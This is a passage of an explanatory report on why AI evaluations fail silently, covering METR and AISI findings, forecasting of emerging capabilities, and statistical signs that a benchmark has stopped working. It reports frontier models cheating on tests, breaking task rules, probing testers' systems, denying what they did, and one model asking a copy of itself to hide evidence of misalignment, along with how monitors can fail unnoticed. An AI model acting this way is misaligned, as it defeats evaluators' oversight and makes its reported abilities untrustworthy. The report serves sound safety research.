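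For GPT-5.6 Sol that horizon would have been more than 270 hours, far above the 16-hour limit, so an informed reader would have distrusted it. But the reader would probably have thought the model was too capable for the test, as with Mythos Preview. A developer might then have written longer tasks, and the model could have cheated on those too.

More moderate cheating could go unnoticed. Take the model from the earlier example, which has a true horizon of four hours and solves 20% of 16-hour tasks. Suppose it cheats successfully on three out of eight tasks it would otherwise fail. It now passes 50% of the 16-hour tasks, so its horizon appears to have risen to about 16 hours, although its real ability has not changed. It also passes more of the short tasks, as a better model would, so the curve looks ordinary.

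Checking reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a model cheats on a run and nobody flags it, METR counts the run as a success, so even the 11.3-hour figure could include some undetected cheating.

### How METR judged the model instead

METR still had to say whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous, so it relied on other evidence: benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on these, METR believed that the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

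This is reasonable evidence about a model that is a little better than its predecessors, but weaker evidence against a sudden change, since the trend describes earlier models and would look the same until a new one departed from it. The developer supplied the benchmark scores, and a model that cheats on METR's tasks might also cheat on the benchmarks. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's account before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

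METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour had been detected. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring had caught other incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself hide evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this behaviour, it would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power.

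METR acknowledges that it might become more worried if a future model showed far less of this behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether the model had improved or was hiding the behaviour, and a traditional pre-release evaluation does not provide that access.

### Cheating in AISI's cybersecurity tests

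AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, is a larger study of cheating. It covers 475 runs for each of five models, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, had to find a hidden string of letters and numbers in a simulated computer system by methods such as exploiting security flaws. The tasks required hacking, but each had rules about which systems and methods were allowed. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke those rules or went outside the task's scope, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

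Britain's safety institute tested five frontier models in cybersecurity evaluations, and all five tried to cheat. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, 7.8% of runs (about 37), according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026). GPT-5.4 had the highest, 14.1% (about 67 runs), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on.

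Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with model capability. AISI takes this as a sign that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model. It probably depends on the test as well. METR suspects that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect the rate, and GPT-5.6 Sol stood out in METR's tests, while AISI found the highest rate in the older GPT-5.4. Testers therefore can't use a model's cheating rate on one set of tasks to correct its scores on another.

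AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds. It used a language model to read the full record of each run, including the reasoning and actions, and label any cheating. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cases people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. If the monitor caught 70% of the runs with cheating and raised no false alarms, a reported rate of 14.1% would mean a true rate of about 20%. The reported rates are lower bounds only if false alarms are rare, because flagging many honest runs could push them above the true rates.

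Asking the models was not a reliable alternative, because they didn't consistently admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, though they may have misunderstood the rules. The effect for testers is the same, since a model that misunderstands the rules will also deny having cheated.

The models' written reasoning had gaps too. Many models wrote nothing about cheating before they cheated. Claude Opus 4.7, which determines how much reasoning it writes, rarely wrote any for the action that broke the rules. In other cases, a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took that action anyway.

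One cyber test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage, though AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. A score would have recorded only that the model failed the task, and not that it had tried to reach the testing systems in order to pass.

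AISI's figures count attempts to cheat, not undetected cheats that inflated a score. Its staff manually review records of runs for every capability result it publishes, and to the best of its knowledge none of those results includes a successful cheat. This is good evidence against obvious cheating, but reviewers could have mistaken a cheat for an honest solution. AISI warns that its methods may work less well on more capable models. It also worries that pressure to test new models quickly will leave outside testers too little time for this review.

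### When test runs are not independent

Counting also assumes that one run does not affect another. This assumption was false in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. METR investigated and found that agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating.

Shared information makes results look more certain than they are. If the outcomes of n runs have an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent runs. With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.2, that is about five independent runs. For a success rate of 50%, the true margin of error would then be about 45 percentage points in each direction, but software that assumes independence would report 10 points.

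### What testers can measure now

METR has since extended its range. Its post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives results from a new collection that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is well beyond the old limit of 16 hours, but the human times for the longest tasks are estimates, so part of the added range depends on judgement about how long the work would take.

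Models did poorly on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement. They are also harder to grade automatically, which removes one opportunity for cheating but makes the results depend on the people or models that grade them.

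METR has also tried a measure that does not rely on passing or failing. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement; on a smaller budget, the agent achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run and found expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 improved the speed by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise. A graded measure does not run out of range as soon as a model completes the task, but this trial covered only one task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

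Developers can also measure how often agents succeed at tasks from the developers' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

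These figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours in OpenAI's everyday research, compared with about a week on METR's tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolated time horizons greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is a good reason not to treat METR's horizon as a forecast of performance at work, and METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs. It does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since an agent may fail at a task in OpenAI's research because it lacks background knowledge that METR's tasks never require. The everyday figure could also understate the danger, since an attacker can choose the kinds of work that AI does best.

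Outside testers have more trouble using this kind of evidence because they depend on the developer for it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal access to judge how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check how it reached them.

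## Can a new capability be forecast before it appears?

Testers could avoid some of these failures if they knew what the next model would be able to do. They could write longer tasks, recheck their graders or retire a test before it stopped working. Researchers have looked for advance warning inside a model while it trains and in the scores of weaker models.

### Order parameters

Physicists use an order parameter to describe abrupt changes in a material. This is a quantity whose value shows which state the material is in. For iron it is the magnetisation, which is zero above about 770°C and appears as the metal cools below that. Testers could use a similar quantity for a neural network to detect that it had entered a new regime, even if its test scores looked the same.

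Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*, derived such quantities for networks that learn one task after another. Learning a second task often damages performance on the first. In a simplified version of their theory, for very wide networks, the damage is

forgetting = 2 × (similarity of relevant features − similarity of rules)

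Two tasks interfere little if they depend on different features of the input, or if they apply the same rule to the same features. Forgetting is worst when they apply different rules to the same features.

The theory also predicts a sharp boundary in the behavior of networks that have a separate output layer for each task and a strong penalty on changing what they have already learned. Let α be the number of training examples per task divided by the network's width, and let s be an overall measure of task similarity, equal to 1 for identical tasks. When α is above 1 and s is positive, the boundary is at α = 1/s², or about 3.2 for one pair of handwritten-digit tasks with s = 0.56. Just below the boundary, the network remembers the first task perfectly and fits every training example of the second, but fails completely on new examples of the second. Above it, the network forgets part of the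 first task but can handle new examples of the second. An evaluation that covered only the first task and the training examples would therefore show perfect results just below the boundary, even though the network had not learned the second task's rule.

This is a real forecast, because researchers can calculate s from the two sets of training data. But the theory of the boundary covers small networks and two tasks that are both known in advance. It predicts how well a network will keep or learn those tasks, not which new abilities a language model will acquire.

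### Signs inside the network

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues looked for early signs of grokking, the delayed jump from memorising examples to answering new ones. They trained a small network on 30% of all sums modulo 113. It soon answered the training sums perfectly, but took about 10,000 passes through the data to answer the rest.

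They then worked out how the finished network did the sums. It represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations, using five main frequencies. This gave the researchers two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the jump. They measured how well the rotation method worked alone by removing everything except the five frequencies from the network's output. They then removed only those five to measure how well the network could still answer the training sums from memory.

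The measures showed three stages of training when applied to earlier copies of the network. The network memorised the training sums in the first 1,400 passes. The rotation method formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, while the ordinary test error stayed flat. The test error dropped only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the network lost its memorised answers. A training penalty on large weights caused this last change, because the rotation method needs smaller weights than memorising does.

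The internal signs therefore began about 8,000 passes before the test results changed. But the researchers knew which five frequencies to look for only because they had studied the finished network. Barez and colleagues say that progress measures typically come from this kind of hindsight, and Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come. Baherwani and colleagues also relied on hindsight when they brought out an ability early by inserting attention patterns from a later copy of the same model.

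### Predicting when a model will learn to copy

Howe (2026) set a harder standard in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*. A forecasting method had to predict when an ability would appear, with a margin of error, before it appeared. The method also had to make no such prediction in training runs where the ability never appeared.

The ability was copying, or continuing a repeated passage the way it went the first time. Language models do this with an attention circuit called an induction head. A simpler circuit, the previous-token head, forms first and attends to the token just before the current one. Howe used its formation as the precursor, a change that reliably comes before the ability.

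Howe trained 30 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Howe also trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on a version of the language without repetition, so there was nothing to copy, and five had only one layer, too few for an induction head.

In the 30 ordinary runs, copying appeared after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The runs formed the precursor in almost the same order as they began copying, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. The alarm gave a median warning of 975 steps, about 15% of the training before copying appeared. In the 15 blocked runs, the alarm never went off.

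A simpler alarm based on the model's overall training error had the same correlation of 0.977, but it detected the jump only as it happened. Its median warning was 50 steps, and in one case it came 25 steps late. The small improvements in copying before the jump did not predict it either, since their timing had almost no correlation with the jump's.

Howe used half of the ordinary runs to set a forecast window of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The window is 300 steps wide, while the actual arrival times spanned 1,750 steps, so the forecast was much more precise than expecting the usual time. Howe then publicly committed to the rule and tested it on new runs with set-ups it had never been used on.

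| Test of the simple alarm | Copying appeared within the window | False alarms in blocked runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up, runs not used to set the window | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Wider model, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Harder artificial language | None given | 10 of 10 |

The last row reports a test designed to make the rule fail. In the harder language, the next token depends partly on the one before, so a previous-token head is useful even to a model that will never copy. The precursor formed in all ten blocked runs and set off a false alarm each time. A combined alarm, which also required the first signs of copying in the model's behaviour, gave no false alarms in these runs. In ten ordinary runs, it ranked the arrival times perfectly, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Howe had specified this combination before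 the test.

The fixed window failed too. When Howe halved the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, the gap between the precursor and copying grew 2.27 times. A gap of 975 steps would become about 2,200, so copying would appear long after the window had closed. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found that the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability's arrival, whatever the training speed. A new rule based on this proportion succeeded in all five blind runs at another learning rate. Nobody yet knows why the proportion is so stable, or whether it would hold for another ability.

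The study is strong evidence that an ability can be forecast, but it covers only one ability in two-layer models trained on artificial languages. The appropriate alarm never went off in any of the 33 blocked runs, though the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The order of events seems to hold more widely. Howe found the precursor before the ability in seven sets of published models from three families, including an early checkpoint of OLMo-2 that had the precursor but could not yet copy. Howe concludes that public models cannot be used to test forecasts for individual runs, because each set-up has only one run. The Pythia models that Baherwani and colleagues used do have ten seeds per size, but for most of training their developers saved checkpoints only every 1,000 steps, which is probably too coarse for an ability that appears early.

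### When a quiet monitor stops working

Another of Howe's results, from 466 grokking runs rather than the language models, matters more for silent failure. Howe built a monitor that combined several internal signals and tuned it to raise false alarms in at most 5% of runs where the jump never came. On networks trained in the ordinary way to recognise handwritten digits, the monitor gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the delay before the jump.

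Howe then used the monitor on runs with a changed training recipe, some of which held the total size of the network's weights fixed, and the warning time collapsed. In ordinary runs, the size of the weights is a good predictor of when the jump will come, and the monitor had used such background signals to rule out false alarms. Under the new recipes, they no longer tracked the jump. A cruder probe, which looked only for the emerging ability, still gave between 4,400 and 16,400 steps' warning, but it gave more false alarms on networks that seemed to be making progress and never acquired the ability.

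A monitor that has stopped working gives the same reading as one with nothing to report, so a missing alarm gives nobody a reason to check. The false alarms in the harder language were visible because anyone who waited would have found that no ability followed. The tuning that made the monitor look trustworthy also caused it to fail, so a developer who chooses monitors by their false-alarm rates might pick the one most likely to fail silently.

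Developers often change their training recipe between model generations, and a new recipe is a likely source of new abilities. A monitor calibrated on the old recipe could therefore fail to give a warning when one would be most useful.

Howe found a partial remedy in a monitor that combined the cruder probe with limits on weight size. The limits came from earlier research into how grokking works and were not fitted to the runs. This monitor still gave 12,400 steps of warning under the changed recipes. Howe recommends recalibrating after any change that could alter the timing. That requires a set of ordinary runs and a set in which the ability is blocked, but a developer of leading models has only one ordinary run and no blocked runs. Removing the training data an ability needs would block it, which is possible in principle at any model size but expensive.

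### Detecting a failure and warning of it

Howe's training-error alarm gave almost no warning time despite its excellent correlation. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, using monitors that read a model while it writes. They focused on repetition loops, a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Each loop begins at a particular token, so they could tell whether an alarm came before or after the loop started.

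The researchers gave 3,630 prompts to three open models with seven or eight billion parameters each and sampled ten responses to each prompt. They trained probes to predict loops from the models' internal activity before they began, and set each probe's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger a false alarm.

| Model | Loops that raised an alarm | Share of those alarms before the loop | Same share for random alarms | Median first alarm |
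|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 100% | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 | 100% | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | 99% | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

On Mistral, the probe detects failures well but is poor at warning of them in advance. A standard measure of how well a monitor separates failed responses from healthy ones, where 1 is perfect, does not capture this difference. All three probes scored above 0.99, but so did a rule that flagged only the last token of any response that reached the length limit. That rule can never give a warning, because the loop has already run to the length limit when the rule flags it.

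The probes also lost much of their ability to warn in advance when De Negri and colleagues tried them on prompts from new sources, but the usual measures didn't show it. The Llama and Mistral probes still caught almost every loop, and false alarms fell below 1%. However, the share of alarms that came before the loop dropped from 59% to 20% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Mistral.

These loops happen within a single response, so the study is not direct evidence about abilities that form over months of training. It does show that any claimed early-warning system should be judged by how long before the event its alarm comes, at a false-alarm rate fixed beforehand. If the alarm comes after a dangerous ability has appeared, it is no more useful than another test result to a developer who wanted to pause training before that point.

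### Forecasting from weaker models

A developer may want a forecast before training starts, when there is no trained model to examine for internal signs of a new capability. The usual approach is to use a scaling law, a formula that relates performance to the computing power used in training. Performance improves with computing power at a different rate in each family of models, so a law fitted to one family may not give accurate forecasts for another.

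Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided this problem by using public benchmark scores in place of computing power. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families and found that three underlying dimensions explained about 97% of the variation. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% on its own. The others mainly reflected reasoning and programming. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's positions on these dimensions and p is its success rate on some harder task, the law has the form

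ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁S₁ + b₂S₂ + b₃S₃

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the benchmark scores of weaker models and used them to predict the results of stronger ones. This worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, and it predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. They also published predictions that they later checked on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that these laws predict more accurately than laws based on computing power or model size.

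The method needs some models that have begun to succeed. Ruan and colleagues could often locate a steep rise using models only slightly better than chance, but if every model scores zero, many curves fit the data equally well. Howe mentions another approach from 2024, which is to fine-tune smaller models on the task itself. The extra training may bring out an ability that they would otherwise show only at a larger size, and researchers can then extrapolate from these results to larger models.

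In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) studied leading models, whose developers often keep their training compute secret. They used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating, which comes from users' votes in head-to-head comparisons, then used that rating to predict its benchmark scores. They chose this method because the data were publicly available. In tests on 38 past models, it was the second most accurate of six methods, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points.

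Their forecasts for January 2026 depended heavily on elicitation. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, they predicted 54% for models with simple tools and 87% for models with the best available ones. They expected well-equipped models to reach 90% around March 2026 and the others in January 2028. The forecasts differ so much because tools greatly affected even a single model's score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with their own simple software and 62% with the best public system. A safety team that forecast from its own basic set-up could expect a dangerous ability to arrive nearly two years later than it does.

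Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low because they were based almost entirely on models that improved through larger-scale initial training. Models trained to reason at length, which had begun to appear with OpenAI's o1, might improve faster. The forecasts' error ranges could not account for this possibility, because they were calculated by resampling the scores of past models. Like METR's error range for GPT-5.6 Sol, they would be the same even if the assumption behind them no longer held.

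Chance also limits these forecasts. Zhao and colleagues could make the same ability appear to grow smoothly or to jump by changing which random seeds they used for the curve. If half the runs at a certain model size scored 90% and half scored 10%, a perfect forecast of the average would be 50%, a score that no run would get. Forecasts from weaker models may therefore be best for estimating the odds that an ability will appear, while signs inside the model could show whether it is appearing in a particular run.

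### Abilities that nobody has named

These methods forecast abilities that someone has already named and can measure. To build the alarm, Howe had to know about copying and the circuit that comes before it. Most abilities that worry safety researchers have no known precursor. Ruan and colleagues needed a benchmark for each ability they predicted. Their three dimensions explain nearly all the variation in scores on the benchmarks they chose, but an ability that none of those benchmarks measures could vary independently of all three.

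Lun Wang gives the example of a model that misleads people by leaving out true facts. If no one has thought to test for this, there are no scores to extrapolate and no finished circuit to study.

Forecasts can still help with the threats to testing that researchers have identified. For example, researchers have rough measures of a model's ability to recognise a test and its ability to keep working for days. If someone found a reliable precursor for either ability, testers would know when to stop relying on tests that assume the model lacks it.

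An alarm for an ability nobody has named in advance would need a general sign that something new was forming. Howe tested one in the grokking runs, using a probe that had no information about the correct answers. At first it seemed to give 34,200 steps' warning, far more than any other method, but in a confirmation test on new runs it raised false alarms on networks that never made the jump. Howe concluded that the probe had mostly been detecting changes to the training recipe, not the ability.

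## Which patterns in the results show that a test no longer works?

Testers cannot forecast an ability that nobody has named, but a new ability may change the pattern of results they already collect. Designers of school and psychological tests have long used patterns in the results to find faulty questions. A pattern is a useful warning only if it usually appears when a test has stopped working and rarely appears otherwise.

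### Scores bunched at the top or bottom

The easiest pattern to see is that all the best models get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for it in 60 benchmarks. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅, with the standard error of that gap, SE:

saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

The index is near 1 when the scores are too close to tell apart. On a 400-question test where the best model scores 95% and the fifth scores 93%, the index is 0.93. If the fifth scores 80%, the index is 0.11. In 29 of the 60 benchmarks, the index was 0.7 or higher. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated. Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private.

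Scores can also bunch well below the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and note that it may end when a new type of model arrives. In an extreme case, every model scores zero on a test of a dangerous ability. The models may lack the ability, or the testers may have given all of them the wrong tools.

Bunched scores are a false alarm when models have really mastered the task, as when every model refuses a set of plainly harmful requests. The index also depends on its settings. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so a 400-question test counts as 20. With all 400, the index in the first example drops from 0.93 to 0.24. When they used the full number of questions across their data, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, out of five, although the ranking hardly changed. The index can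 therefore help testers decide which benchmark to examine first, but it is a poor basis for a fixed cut-off. It also does not detect a test whose scores are well spread but measure the wrong thing.

### A break in a steady trend

A sudden change in the pace of progress might mean that models have begun to work differently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale to track progress after any single benchmark saturates. It then fits two straight lines to the capability of the leading models over time, and counts an acceleration if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first.

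In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, this alarm usually went off within two or three months. In simulations where nothing changed, it went off 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the amount of noise and the period observed. If one period in ten contained a real doubling and the alarm always caught it, only about 23% of alarms would indicate a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend the alarm only as a prompt for further investigation.

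Analysis of the real data found a break in April 2024, a few months before reasoning models became common. Progress sped up by a factor of 1.95, just short of the threshold, so the alarm would not have gone off.

Even a correct alarm does not show whether the models or the tests have changed, since models that learn to cheat would also appear to improve faster. A test can also fail without any break in the trend. For example, scores on Natural Questions could keep rising smoothly while most of the remaining "errors" came from mistakes in the answer key.

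### Benchmarks that drift apart

If scores on two benchmarks have always risen together and a new model improves on only one, something about that model or one of the tests may be different. Researchers usually study such relationships with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain why scores move together.

Scores on different capability benchmarks are strongly correlated. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a public leaderboard from July 2026. Among 96 model configurations with complete results on twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.79, and the largest of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

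*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that in such analyses this factor is often a stand-in for model size, so it may not be an ability. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Scores on two benchmarks could therefore rise together for years just because newer models are better at most things. If the scores later diverge, that may be because the benchmarks never measured the same ability.

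Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors. Zhu's own two tests conflicted. The standard rule kept only one factor, but three factors predicted a benchmark left out of the analysis better than a simple average of the other benchmarks did, at least with the linear methods that fitted best.

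Safety benchmarks are less uniform. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight of them and found that one factor explained 47% of the variation between models and three explained 77%. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, and its correlations with the other two were between −0.67 and −0.77. So models that refuse more harmful requests generally also refuse more harmless ones. A model that did well on both kinds of benchmark would break this pattern. It might have better judgement, or it might have learned to recognise the benchmarks.

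Correlations can also weaken because the models being compared have more similar scores, even if neither test has changed. For example, if testers look only at recent models, and these models' scores on one benchmark vary half as much as those of the full set, a correlation of 0.79 falls to about 0.54. Each of these analyses covers a single point in time, so they do not establish how often correlations between benchmarks weaken by chance. Tracking correlations would also fail to detect a model that recognises every safety test and behaves well in all of them, because its scores would rise together.

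### Right answers to the wrong questions

Total scores can look normal when the answers behind them do not. Item response theory, which exam designers use, makes a prediction for each question, or item. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, a model passes an item with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates weaker models from stronger ones. Software estimates these values from many models' answers.

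Suppose the formula gives a new model a 10% chance of solving a hard item and a 90% chance of solving an easy one. The model solves the hard item and fails the easy one, so its total is one out of two, as expected. To measure how surprising the answers are, testers take each result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), subtract the predicted chance of a pass, p, and divide by the square root of p(1 − p), which is 0.3 for both items. These standardised residuals are (1 − 0.1)/0.3 = 3 and (0 − 0.9)/0.3 = −3. The average of their squares is 9, where about 1 is normal, and statisticians call such a pattern misfit.

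This result from one pair of items is weak evidence, because it has a 1% chance of occurring by luck and would turn up about twice among 200 models. An average of 9 over a hundred items would be very hard to explain as luck.

If a model passes hard items but fails easy ones, testers would still have to find the cause. The model may have seen the hard items during training, or failed the easy ones on purpose. The answer key may be wrong. The model may also solve problems in a new way, so that items that were hard for earlier models are easy for it. This last cause would be a change in kind for any test that relied on the old order of difficulty.

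Other causes are harmless. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with the English original. Difficulty differed significantly for 21% of items in Spanish and 69% in Swahili, so a change in test conditions can look like a change in the model. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) found that weak models produced far more odd patterns on medical benchmarks than strong ones, mainly because they were easily confused by question format.

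Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether misfit could detect a model that behaves differently when it is being evaluated. They told models they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible. They set the alarm to flag 10% of ordinary models, about 17 of the 171 in their comparison group.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Share of runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 90% |
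| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 97% |
| On every item | 35% |

Misfit missed most of these runs because a model that is cautious on every item looks like an ordinary model that is safer. Comparing the model's estimated ability with its own past results caught 84% of them, and the two checks together caught at least 94% of runs of every type. However, a newly trained model has no past results to compare with, and using a second check adds false alarms. The models in these runs were also following a simple instruction, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that a model which schemes could vary its answers more carefully and be harder to catch.

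### Disagreement between graders

When several strong models agree with one another but not with the answer key, the key is often wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to flag items whose key may be wrong, using 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. For each item, they fitted one curve on which a very strong model would always match the key and another on which it never would, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

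This flagged 874 items, of which 81% were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of unflagged items. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading the views of several strong models, so the figures would not reveal a mistake that strong models share.

When a model agrees with wrong answers in a test's answer key, that can also be a warning. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with the wrong labels on mislabelled items 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training material may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

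The alarm doesn't work when all models give the same answer. Land and Bikel had to exclude 8% of items for this reason, and a large share of those were safety questions.

Graders of free-text answers have the same weakness. Suppose two graders each recognise only 30% of a new model's harmful advice. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about 42% of the harmful answers, and testers will notice. If they recognise the same 30%, they will never disagree about harmful answers. Two copies of one AI model are likely to make mostly the same mistakes, so testers learn more by comparing graders of different kinds.

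### Conclusions that depend on the analyst

Another warning sign is that reasonable analysts reach different answers from the same data. METR reported in March 2026 that its time horizon estimates were becoming more sensitive to analysts' choices as it ran out of sufficiently hard tasks. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model it had tested at the time.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
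|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only those tasks and correct their lengths | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The 9-hour result is strange because giving the model credit for more tasks lowered its score. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there have a large effect on the fit. They flatten the curve, which then falls to 50% at a longer task length. Many tasks longer than 12 hours would have constrained the curve at that end, but METR had few, and none longer than 30 hours.

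The drop in Opus 4.6's horizon when public tasks were left out came mostly from a handful of public research problems that it had solved unusually well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5–10%.

The task lengths are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third of a task's true length and three times that length. The longest tasks in the set are probably there partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this is very uncertain. When METR added about as much error again to the data, the effect on the horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

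All these figures lie within the wide error range that METR had already published for Opus 4.6. Trying other analyses is more informative when the choice of analysis moves the estimate outside the error range, as the treatment of cheating did for GPT-5.6 Sol. This check cannot reveal a mistaken assumption that every analysis shares, such as the idea that human working time measures difficulty for AI. Nobody has measured how often the check gives false alarms. An analyst who tries enough methods will eventually find one that changes the conclusion, so testers should choose the alternative analyses before they see the results.

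### Statistical tests for a shift in the data

Machine-learning researchers have a more general tool, the two-sample test, which estimates whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same source. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) studied such tests in *Failing Loudly* because image-recognition systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change. They added noise to images, rotated them or removed examples of one category, and checked which tests detected the change.

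The best method compared an ordinary image classifier's outputs on the old and new images. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected 47% of the shifts with 100 images and 79% with 10,000. Some shifts were much harder to detect. When the researchers removed images of one category, the method detected the change 7% of the time with 100 images and 70% with 10,000.

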